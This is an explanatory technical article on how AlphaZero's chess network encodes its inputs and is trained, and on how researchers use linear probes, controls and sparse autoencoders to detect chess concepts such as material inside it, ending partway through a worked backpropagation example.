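# How AlphaZero's network learns legal moves, material and other board-game concepts

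## What AlphaZero's network is given and what it is trained to predict

AlphaZero is a program that learns chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves. DeepMind introduced it in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which reported that the chess version overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of 1,000 games against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

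AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable constants, the weights, start out random. It takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore lines of play and returns improved move probabilities. Training adjusts the weights only to bring the network's outputs closer to the search's probabilities and the results of finished games. Yet researchers who examine the numbers inside a trained network find that many of them track things chess players have names for, such as who has more pieces or what is under attack.

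### The position as numbers

The network receives a chess position as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes, each with one number per square. Six planes record the pieces of the player to move, one per type of piece, and six record the opponent's. Each of these planes has a 1 wherever a piece of its type stands and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before, since a third occurrence is a draw. AlphaZero stacks these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. Another seven planes, which bring the total to 119, each repeat a single number over all 64 squares. They give the colour of the player to move, the number of moves so far, the number of moves without progress (fifty make a draw), and whether each side can still castle on each wing.

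The program turns the board round when Black is to move, so that the player to move always plays "up" the grid. The network can therefore use the same weights for both colours.

The history of earlier positions is partly unnecessary. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the main study of human concepts inside the chess network, describes a version with 21 planes and no history, and says that earlier positions improve performance only marginally. The paper treats the current position as complete by itself, which is almost true. The exception is en passant, the capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares. No plane marks it, so only a comparison with the previous position shows when it is available.

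This encoding marks every piece, whether queen or pawn, with a 1 in the plane for its type. Summing a plane gives the number of pieces of that type, but the encoding doesn't indicate how important each type is or where a piece can move.

### The trunk

The planes pass into the trunk, a stack of 20 layers that both outputs share. Each layer produces 256 numbers for every square, or 8×8×256 = 16,384 in all. These numbers are the activations, and most of the evidence about concepts comes from reading them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the trunk is one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks, though people usually describe it as 20 residual blocks.

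A convolutional layer works locally. Each of its 256 filters is a set of weights that combines the numbers on a square and its eight neighbours into one new number, and the layer applies the same weights at every square. A residual block contains two such convolutions and adds their outcome to what came in:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

Here zˡ denotes the activations after layer l, and gˡ denotes that layer's two convolutions and the steps that rescale the numbers to a common range. ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces negative numbers with zero. OpenSpiel's *alpha zero*, the documentation of an open-source version, lists the same ingredients. Because a block adds to its input, a quantity that an early layer computes can survive to the end of the trunk, and later layers can build on it. McGrath and colleagues found that the same activation in neighbouring layers typically responds to similar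 positions.

The local filters also limit how quickly information crosses the board. After the first layer, an activation depends only on its own square and the adjacent ones. Each residual block extends this reach by two squares in every direction. A rook on a1 and a target on a8 are seven squares apart, so no activation on any square can depend on both until the fourth layer. Silver and colleagues conceded that this design arguably suits chess less well than Go, because a queen can cross the board in one move.

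### The policy head and the value head

The policy head takes the trunk's final activations and produces an 8×8×73 block of 4,672 numbers, one for each combination of starting square and type of move. Of the 73 planes, 56 stand for "queen moves" of one to seven squares in the eight compass directions, and 8 stand for knight jumps. The other 9 cover pawn promotions to a knight, bishop or rook, either straight ahead or with a capture to one side. A pawn that reaches the last rank through a queen-move entry becomes a queen. A softmax converts the 4,672 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

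An entry in this block specifies a starting square and a displacement, but not the piece. "From e2, two squares north" is a pawn's double step if a pawn stands on e2, a rook move if a rook does, and no move if the square is empty. More than half of the entries can never be a move in any position, mostly because they lead off the board. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, leaves such entries out, so its *Neural network topology* lists 1,858 moves. AlphaZero itself sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others. Whether it also does this when computing the training error is a separate question that is important for how the network learns legality.

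The value head is small by comparison. It condenses the 256 numbers on each square into one, feeds the resulting 64 numbers to a layer of 256 units, and combines those units into a single output. A tanh function maps that output to the range from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). Whatever the trunk computes about material or king safety can affect the value prediction only through those 64 numbers. Leela's current version instead has three outputs, for win, draw and loss.

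### The loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong the two outputs are. For one position, AlphaZero's loss is

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

and its symbols have these meanings:

- z is the result of the game in which the position occurred: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
- v is the value head's prediction of z.
- π is the list of move probabilities that the search returned for the position.
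- p is the list of move probabilities from the policy head. The product πᵀ log p multiplies the logarithm of each entry of p by the matching entry of π and adds up the results.
- θ stands for all the weights of the network, ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, and c for a constant that sets how strongly the loss discourages large weights.

In an invented example, the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, but the value head had predicted 0.2, giving a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. Of the search's 800 simulations, 600 began with one move and 200 with another, so π is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The policy head had given them 0.5 and 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.4 over other moves. With natural logarithms, the policy part of the loss is about 1.10. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.56, if the policy head matched the search exactly. The 0.4 given to other moves raises the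 loss even though π is zero for those moves, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and this leaves less for the two moves the search favoured.

The prediction that minimises the squared error over many similar positions is their average result, so a value of 0 can mean a dead draw or an even chance of winning and losing. The result is a crude label because every position in a game is labelled with the game's final result, from the point of view of the player to move. If a player wins a queen and later blunders into checkmate, the position with the extra queen is labelled as a loss for that player. The advantage of the queen becomes clear only over a great many games.

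The formula has no term for pieces, threats or legal moves, and it does not reward winning quickly. In *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero-style agents for the board game Hex often took more moves than they needed in won positions, and attributed this to the lack of a reward for winning quickly.

### Once round the training loop

The training data come from self-play games, in which the current network, using search, plays both sides. The numbers below describe the training run that McGrath and colleagues did for their study. That run was somewhat longer than the original, which had 700,000 steps.

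At each turn the search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favoring moves with a high probability from the policy head, good values so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the search tree, the network evaluates that position, and the value is added to the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, each possible move's share of the visits gives π. For the first thirty plies (single moves by one side), the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and afterwards it picks the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities so that the games differ.

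A game ends under the rules of chess or at 512 plies. Resignation is also enabled in 80% of games, where the program resigns if the value output gives it an expected score of 5% or less. The other 20% are played to the end. The positions, with their π and z, go into a buffer that holds the latest 1 million positions. On average, at most 30 positions come from each game, because successive positions are nearly the same.

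Meanwhile, each training step draws a batch of 4,096 positions from the buffer. Backpropagation works out how the loss would change with every weight, and the program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Every 1,000 steps, the program saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and self-play switches to the newer weights. After one million steps, the network has processed about four billion positions, counting repeats. The original run was similar in scale. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate 44 million games in nine hours.

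The loop improves the network because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy head does alone. The journal version of the concept study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, calls p the program's "prior". The search revises this prior, and training then moves p towards the revised version. At the start of training, the network's outputs are useless. The only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who has won a finished game and let the search recognise checkmate when a simulation happens to reach it. Everything the network later encodes about chess derives from this information.

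### What DeepMind supplied

AlphaZero had no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, but it used them in several ways, which Silver and colleagues list. The search had a perfect copy of the rules, which it used to play moves forward, detect the end of a game and score it, and it considered only legal moves. AlphaZero's designers also relied on the rules when they gave castling rights and repetitions separate planes in the encoding and used queen moves and knight jumps to cover how pieces move. The typical number of legal moves determined the amount of exploration noise, and the typical length of a game determined how long a game could run before the program declared it a draw.

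The network, by contrast, has no access to the code that implements the rules and receives only the 119 planes as input. The castling planes come closest to indicating which moves are legal, but they show only whether a side still has the right to castle, which it can have while a bishop is in the way. The network is given no piece values, list of legal moves or human games.

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* changed the rules of chess in nine small ways, such as abolishing castling or letting pawns move sideways, and trained a new network from random weights for each variant, with the rest of the set-up unchanged. The new networks played differently under the changed rules, and the relative values of the pieces, estimated from their games, also shifted. Where pawns gained mobility, the other pieces were worth less relative to pawns.

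Earlier learning programs were given much more input about the position than AlphaZero's network. NeuroChess, from 1995, used 175 hand-made input features, which the review *Chess AI* says included the number of weak pawns. KnightCap had a table of which pieces attack or defend which squares, and Giraffe had maps of the lowest-valued attacker and defender of each square. AlphaZero's network receives none of these quantities as input, so its layers have to compute any that it uses.

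### Hand-written evaluations and the definition of a concept

Material and mobility are natural concepts to look for in AlphaZero's network because chess programmers had long expressed them as formulas. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess proposed scoring a position by adding terms for each side's pieces, pawn weaknesses and mobility. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played in 2017, used the same method with many more terms. It described a position by a list of hand-written features φ(s), multiplied each by a weight set by people and automatic tuning, and summed the results: v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw. The features that Silver and colleagues list include material values that differ between middlegame and endgame, mobility and trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first played out any pending captures.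 Stockfish's total and AlphaZero's v both estimate how well a player stands, so it is reasonable to ask whether the network reaches its estimate through similar terms.

Answering that question requires a definition of "concept" that a computer can apply to millions of positions. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function, specified by a person, that takes the network's input and returns a number. In symbols, the function is c: ℝᵈ → ℝ, where d is the number of values in the input. The result can be 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, a whole number, such as the difference in pawns, or a continuous score, such as Stockfish's total evaluation. McGrath and colleagues used the terms that Stockfish 8 makes available, including material, mobility, threats, king safety and space, mostly as the difference between one side's score and the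 other's. They also wrote 116 concepts for features such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

Under this definition, a concept's value depends only on the position, not on the network or how far its training has gone, so a researcher can compare layers and checkpoints against the same concept. The definition covers functions of very different difficulty. Material is a weighted sum of the input planes and takes a single multiplication and addition per piece. Mobility scores how many squares a side's pieces attack or can reach, which depends on what stands between a piece and the edge of the board. "The move from e2 to e4 is legal" is also a concept, and it can depend on the whole position because the move must not leave the king in check. Mobility can also differ greatly from the number of legal moves. A player in check may have a single legal move while their pieces still attack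 twenty squares.

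## How researchers detect a concept inside the network

To test whether a layer of AlphaZero's trunk encodes a concept, such as "the player to move can capture the queen", researchers measure how well a very simple formula, called a linear probe, can predict the concept's value from the layer's 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer in many checkpoints, without changing the weights of AlphaZero's network.

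### The linear probe

For a graded concept, such as the difference in pawns, the probe is a weighted sum:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The probe's answer is "yes" if that number is above one half.

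McGrath and colleagues chose w and b to minimise the following quantity over N training positions, where cₙ is the concept's true value in position n:

(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

The first term is the average squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, in which ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe depends on only a small share of the activations. According to *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), the L1 penalty has been a default choice in linear probing. McGrath and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.003 and 0.01 for graded concepts and between 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no ones.

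The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting. Without it, a weighted sum with 16,384 free weights, fitted to 100,000 positions, would reproduce about 16% of the variation in random numbers.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human chess. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 positions for training the probes, 30,000 for choosing λ and another 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarer concepts. They preferred human games to self-play because self-play positions change as the network improves. With a fixed set of positions, any difference between two checkpoints must come from the network.

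### Scores and the what-when-where plot

For graded concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. If the squared errors add up to a quarter of what they would be for the constant prediction, r² is 0.75.

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. On a balanced test set, guessing gets half the answers right and scores 0, while 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

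The scores for each concept form a grid, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call this a what-when-where plot, because it shows what concept the network encodes, when in training it becomes predictable, and where in the trunk. In the grid for Stockfish 8's total evaluation, for example, r² exceeds 0.75 after ten layers at 64,000 training steps. A second network, trained from different random weights, produced similar grids.

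McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no particular score separates a concept that is present from one that is absent. They trust sharp jumps in the score between neighbouring layers or checkpoints more than the score itself.

### Controls

A probe's score means little without a comparison, and McGrath and colleagues point out that the grid already contains two. The first is layer 0, where the probe is fitted to the raw input planes. If that probe does as well as one fitted to layer 10, the network has not made the concept easier to predict. The second is training step 0, when the network has random weights. This comparison matters because the input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384, so even random layers give a probe more numbers to combine.

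The third control replaces the concept with a random number for each position. If probes could predict these numbers, their success would come from their own flexibility rather than from anything about chess. The probes scored zero everywhere.

Lovering and colleagues used a different control for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The concepts they tested are patterns of pieces, such as the "bridge", in which a player can connect two pieces whatever the opponent does. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without. The boards without it had the same numbers of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered at random.

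For the control, Lovering and colleagues shuffled the contents of each board's cells, using the same random rearrangement every time, and fitted new probes to the network's activations on these boards, keeping the labels the same. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original because the rearrangement is reversible, but neighbouring pieces are no longer neighbours and the position makes no sense in Hex. If a probe does equally well on shuffled boards, it must be detecting the pattern without help from anything the network learned about the game. They therefore report "selectivity", the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones.

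### How a score can rise when no information is added

Every concept is a function of the input, and later layers receive only the output of earlier ones. The data-processing inequality therefore implies that if z² is computed from z¹ alone, z² cannot contain more information about a concept than z¹ does. Yet the scores of many concepts rise from layer to layer.

A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict a concept. In an invented example, let x₁ be 1 if a certain square is occupied and 0 if it is empty, let x₂ be the same for a second square, and let the concept be 1 when exactly one of them is occupied and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ predicts the concept better than the concept's average does, so r² is 0. Suppose a layer then computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both squares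 are occupied. The weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals the concept exactly, so r² is 1. The layer added no information, since h follows from x₁ and x₂, but it did the part of the computation that a weighted sum cannot do.

McGrath and colleagues connect their scores to a formal measure of this kind called predictive V-information, the information available to an observer who can use only certain functions. If those functions are linear, it is proportional to the r² of the best one.

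The probe should be simple for the same reason. A powerful enough probe could compute the concept from the raw input on its own, and would then score well at every layer, even in an untrained network.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns these considerations into a scale. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from simple facts about the input, and the ceiling is the score that the full input allows. For a chess concept the ceiling is 1. The normalised score is

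U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied it to published probes of Othello-GPT, a network that receives only the list of moves in a game of Othello. Each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's, so the network has to compute the current colours from the moves. A predictor that was given who placed each disc, but ignored all flips, classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. A linear probe of the network reached 74%, which is well above chance (46%) but below the 80% floor, so U = −0.30. When the squares were instead labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%, against a floor of 81%.

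The network was the same in both cases, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A poorly chosen definition of the concept can therefore produce a low score. AlphaZero's input is already arranged from the point of view of the player to move, which avoids this particular problem.

### Why a sparse probe can fail on a piece count

McGrath and colleagues found that linear probes could predict each player's piece count at every layer, including the input, and at every training step, but could predict the difference between the two counts only after training. However, that difference is an exact weighted sum of the input planes, with a weight of 1 for each of the player's own pieces and −1 for each opposing piece, so a linear probe on the raw input should score 1.

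The L1 penalty can produce this result. The kings need no weights, since each side always has one. Pawns can stand on 48 squares, and knights, bishops, rooks and queens on all 64. An exact count of one player's pieces therefore needs 48 + 4 × 64 = 304 weights of size 1, and the difference between the players needs 608.

At λ = 0.003, the weakest penalty used for graded concepts, those weights add about 0.91 and 1.82 to the loss. Whether using them still lowers the total loss depends on how much the quantity varies. Suppose that one player's count has a variance of 9 over the positions in the data, while the difference, which is usually close to zero, has a variance of 1. The table compares the exact formula with a probe that has no weights and always predicts the average.

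| Quantity | Weights needed | Penalty for the exact formula | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's piece count | 304 | 0.91 | 9 |
| Difference between the players | 608 | 1.82 | 1 |

The exact formula has a far lower regularized loss than predicting the average every time when the target is one player's count, but a higher loss when the target is the difference. For the difference, the fitted probe will therefore fall somewhere between the two, with weights on the most informative squares and pieces, and will score below 1. Larger values of λ lower the score further.

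If a later layer has a single activation equal to the difference, one weight of size 1 is enough, the penalty is 0.003, and the score jumps. The rise reflects a real change in the network, which has combined hundreds of numbers into one. McGrath and colleagues likewise conclude that the later layers encode the difference compactly. The lower scores in early layers don't show that those layers lacked the information. Scale also affects the score, because input values for pieces are 0 or 1 while activations can go up to 15, and a larger activation needs a smaller weight, which carries a smaller penalty.

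In a second, hypothetical case from McGrath and colleagues, one of a layer's 256 planes has a positive number on the queen's square whenever the opponent's queen can be captured, and zeros elsewhere. The plane fully records whether the queen can be captured, but a probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares to extract this. The penalty tends to remove the weights for squares where queens are rarely attacked, so the probe misses those cases.

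Probes that predict a property of one square at a time need fewer weights than probes that read the whole board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, used 1×1 probes, which read only the activations on the square itself, and 3×3 probes, which also read those on its neighbours. In AlphaZero's trunk, a 1×1 probe would need 256 weights and a 3×3 probe 2,304, compared with 16,384 for a whole-board probe. These smaller probes suit properties that each square has separately, such as whether it is under attack, but counting pieces still requires adding up the whole board.

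### Correlated concepts

A probe can succeed by using something that merely correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues measured which pieces on the board correlate with high values of individual activations in AlphaZero's first layer. One activation at e4 responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. It depends only on the three-by-three block of squares centred on e4, but it also correlates with rooks on a1 and a8, because this pattern occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. Using this activation could therefore make a probe for "there is a rook on a1" more accurate, even though the contents of a1 cannot affect the activation.

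Testing on new positions does not solve this, because the same correlation holds in other human games. Researchers also cannot always find positions in which only one concept changes. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so both concepts change. Lovering and colleagues could control such correlations better because they generated their Hex boards artificially, though these boards differ from those in real games.

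Even if the probe has found the right concept, the network may not use it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human player of a given rating would choose. They defined 172 yes-or-no concepts, collected up to 5,000 positions with each concept and 5,000 without, and fitted probes with an L1 penalty at each of eleven rating settings. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy (0.92 on McGrath and colleagues' scale), which hardly varied with the rating. Probes fitted at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

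Maia-2's moves changed much more with the rating setting than the probe scores did. Researchers selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. On these positions, it chose the best move 14% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time for ratings from 1800 to 1999. The information was therefore present in the network even at settings where the network mostly failed to use it.

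*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) similarly reports that probes of Leela could predict the squares of the opponent's future moves even where this information had no strong direct effect on the network's output. To determine whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the network.

### Low scores

The sparsity penalty is one reason to be careful with low scores. McGrath and colleagues found that pawn concepts were disproportionately common among the low-scoring concepts. They suggest that the penalty may affect pawn concepts more because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe needs more weights to cover them.

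The network may also encode a concept in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as with the two squares in the example above. This could explain scores that peak in an early layer and then fall. Alternatively, the network may have used the information for a further computation and then discarded it. A probe with more capacity could help distinguish these explanations, but it might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network.

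A probe can also score low because the concept includes a judgement. Stockfish's score for threats depends on which threats exist and how much its programmers thought each kind was worth. If a network detects every threat but values them differently, the probe will get a low score. McGrath and colleagues obtained higher scores for narrower questions, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from the definition or the probe.

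### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has defined in advance. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that studying AlphaZero through human concepts limits what people can discover in it, and searches for concepts without using human labels.

McGrath and colleagues had already tried one such method, non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the 256 activations on each square as a weighted sum of 36 recurring patterns, with no negative weights. Some patterns had a clear meaning, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

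Sparse autoencoders are now a common alternative. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, define them by the approximation

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

where x is a list of activations, each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, that states how strongly "feature" i is active for this input. One part of the autoencoder computes the fᵢ from x, and another rebuilds x from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error together with a penalty on active features, so only a few fᵢ are above zero at a time.

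There can be many more features than activations because, according to *Position* (2025), a dataset may contain a great many concepts while each item contains few. A chess position likewise contains only a handful of the possible forks and pins.

This procedure does not guarantee that a feature corresponds to a human concept. Researchers often test it on board games because a program can label every position. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes a common set of 768 yes-or-no labels, which record whether each of 12 types of piece stands on each of the 64 squares. To calculate the "coverage" score, researchers treat a feature as a "yes" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, then measure how well the features match the labels. A companion score measures how well the features together reconstruct the board. Karvonen and colleagues trained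 their autoencoders on chess and Othello language models, which receive lists of moves and must infer where the pieces are. High scores on the same test would prove much less about AlphaZero, because its input planes already contain the answers to all 768 questions.

These scores have limits even for the models they were designed for. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a new design with four others on the board-game tests and found no significant difference between them. Comparisons also need equal sparsity. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), eight autoencoders for Othello-GPT, trained with the usual settings for their designs, averaged between 32.5 and 1,808 active features per input, so a raw comparison would have mixed the effect of the design with the effect of the number of active features. That study also measures "loss recovered",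 which is how much of the network's predictive accuracy survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the network's activations. A score of 0 corresponds to setting the activations to zero, and 1 to leaving them unchanged.

Researchers often combine autoencoders with labelled concepts. Jiao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on lists of 1,024 activations from Maia-2, and used 93 labelled concepts to decide which version to keep. For each of their 172 concepts, they then ranked the features by how well each feature's activation separated positions with the concept from positions without it. Choosing and naming features this way depends on human definitions, so correlated concepts are again a problem.

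Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to a recent version of Leela in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. One of their tools, the transcoder, uses sparse features to predict the output of a part of the network from its input. It therefore describes a step of computation rather than a single set of activations. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature or individual unit of the network responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, and individual units averaged 2.05.

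Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for selected features and measured each feature's precision (how often its rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when its rule holds). A feature for opposing knights scored 100% on both. One for squares from which the opposing queen threatens immediate checkmate had 67% precision and only 10% recall. They attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of what people regard as one concept.

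## How backpropagation builds features inside the network

AlphaZero's loss has no term for chess concepts, so a feature such as a material count can form only if the weight changes that produce it lower the loss. Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight by applying the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, from the network's two outputs to its input. The program then multiplies each derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the matching weight.

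### The errors at the two heads

The value part of the loss is (z − v)², and its derivative with respect to the prediction v is 2(v − z). The prediction is v = tanh(s), where s is the weighted sum in the value head's last unit. The slope of tanh is 1 − v², so the error at s is

∂L/∂s = 2(v − z)(1 − v²)

In the earlier invented example, the value head predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win. The error is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6 at v and −1.6 × (1 − 0.2²) ≈ −1.54 at s. Because the error at s is negative, raising s lowers the loss. The factor 1 − v² makes the error at s small when v is close to −1 or 1, even if the prediction is wrong. With v = −0.99 and z = 1, the error at s is only about −0.08.

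For the policy head, let ℓᵢ be the score of move i before the softmax, so that pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Since the search's probabilities add up to 1, the policy part of the loss becomes

−πᵀ log p = −Σᵢ πᵢℓᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to ℓᵢ is pᵢ − πᵢ. In the same example, the search gave two moves 0.75 and 0.25, and the policy head gave them 0.5 and 0.1. Their errors are −0.25 and −0.15, and the remaining moves share an error of +0.40. A training step therefore raises the scores of the two moves that the search favoured and lowers the others. If the program leaves illegal moves in the softmax, they receive a positive error as well, and the next section works out how large it is.

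### From errors to weight changes

Consider a unit that computes the weighted sum s = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ from the activations hⱼ of the layer below. If δ is the error at s, the chain rule gives two results:

∂L/∂wⱼ = δhⱼ and ∂L/∂hⱼ = δwⱼ

The derivative for the weight wⱼ is the error multiplied by the weight's input, hⱼ. A position where hⱼ is zero does not change wⱼ. If hⱼ is positive mostly in positions that the network rates too low, the errors are mostly negative when hⱼ is positive, and wⱼ grows over many positions. If the errors are as often positive as negative, the changes cancel.

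Backpropagation passes the derivative for the activation down to the layer below as an error. This error is proportional to the activation's outgoing weight, wⱼ, so an unused activation, whose outgoing weight is zero, receives no error. As an activation becomes useful, its outgoing weight grows and it receives larger errors, which change the weights that compute it. A feature and the weights that use it can therefore strengthen each other from a small random start.

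### Through a residual block

Let δˡ stand for the errors at the 16,384 activations after layer l. A residual block computes zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹)), so the errors one layer down are

δˡ⁻¹ = Dˡδˡ + (Jˡ)ᵀDˡδˡ

Dˡ keeps the errors of activations that the ReLU let through and sets the others to zero. In McGrath and colleagues' network, which also caps activations at 15, Dˡ also zeroes the errors of capped activations. Jˡ is the matrix of derivatives of the block's two convolutions, including their rescaling steps.

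The term Dˡδˡ is a plain copy that lets errors from the heads reach the early layers without passing through the weights of every block in between. In a chain without such copies, a factor of one half per layer would shrink an error to about two millionths of its size over 19 layers. The other term, (Jˡ)ᵀDˡδˡ, accounts for what later blocks compute from zˡ⁻¹. If block 12 detects forks using a map of attacked squares from block 5, errors in judging forks also change the weights of block 5.

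### Two heads and one trunk

The loss adds the value part and the policy part, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Each activation in the trunk's final layer therefore receives errors from both heads. Suppose for simplicity that an activation h enters the value sum with weight a and the score of move i with weight bᵢ. Then

∂L/∂h = 2(v − z)(1 − v²)a + Σᵢ (pᵢ − πᵢ)bᵢ

The real heads have further layers in between, and backpropagation includes their effect in the same way.

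Let h be an activation that is high when the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. Its weight is 0.5 in the value sum and 0.4 in the score of the capturing move, the one to which the search gave a probability of 0.75. The value head contributes −1.54 × 0.5 = −0.77 to the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and the policy head contributes −0.25 × 0.4 = −0.10, for a total of −0.87. Because both contributions are negative, gradient descent on either head's loss would change the trunk's weights to make h larger in this position. A feature that helps only one head would receive only that head's contribution.

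If the player had lost the game, the value head's contribution would have been +1.15 and outweighed the policy head's. The two contributions agree for this feature on average over many games, but they may not for others. When a feature improves one head's predictions and worsens the other's, the errors partly cancel.

### One filter for 64 squares

A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every square, so each weight collects derivatives from the whole board:

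∂L/∂wₖ = Σ_q δ(q) z(q + k)

Here wₖ is the weight for the neighbour in direction k, z(q + k) is the activation on that neighbour of square q, and δ(q) is the error at the filter's output on q. Suppose a filter starts to detect a pawn with a friendly pawn diagonally behind it, and in most training examples the two pawns are on e4 and d3. The filter uses the same weights on every square, so it will also detect a pawn on b5 defended by one on a4, even if that pair never occurred in training.

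This sharing also reduces the number of weights. A convolution from 256 planes to 256 planes has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of activations would have about 268 million and would have to learn the pawn pattern again for each square. The disadvantage of sharing is that the same pattern can matter more on some squares than on others, as with a pawn close to promotion. The value head can make this distinction because its layer of 256 units has separate weights for the 64 squares.

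Each filter in AlphaZero's chess network reads only adjacent squares, so the network starts with information about which squares are neighbours. In Lovering and colleagues' Hex agents, the network's list of numbers for each cell did not reflect the board's layout until halfway through training.

### A material detector worked out by hand

A network with three weights is enough to show how a hidden unit can acquire a meaning. This invented network has one hidden unit h and one output v:

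h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ and v = tanh(a·h)

The input x₁ is +1 if the player to move has an extra queen and −1 if the opponent has one. The input x₂ is an irrelevant feature that is also +1 or −1. The training data are the four possible combinations, and the player with the extra queen always wins, so z = x₁. Training starts from u₁ = u₂ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, so the hidden unit initially responds equally to both inputs.

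The downhill push on uᵢ is the negative of its derivative, 2(z − v)(1 − v²)·a·xᵢ. For the four positions it comes to:

| x₁ | x₂ | Result z | Prediction v | Push on u₁ | Push on u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.100 | +0.891 | +0.891 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.100 | +0.891 | +0.891 |
| Mean | | | | +0.946 | −0.054 |

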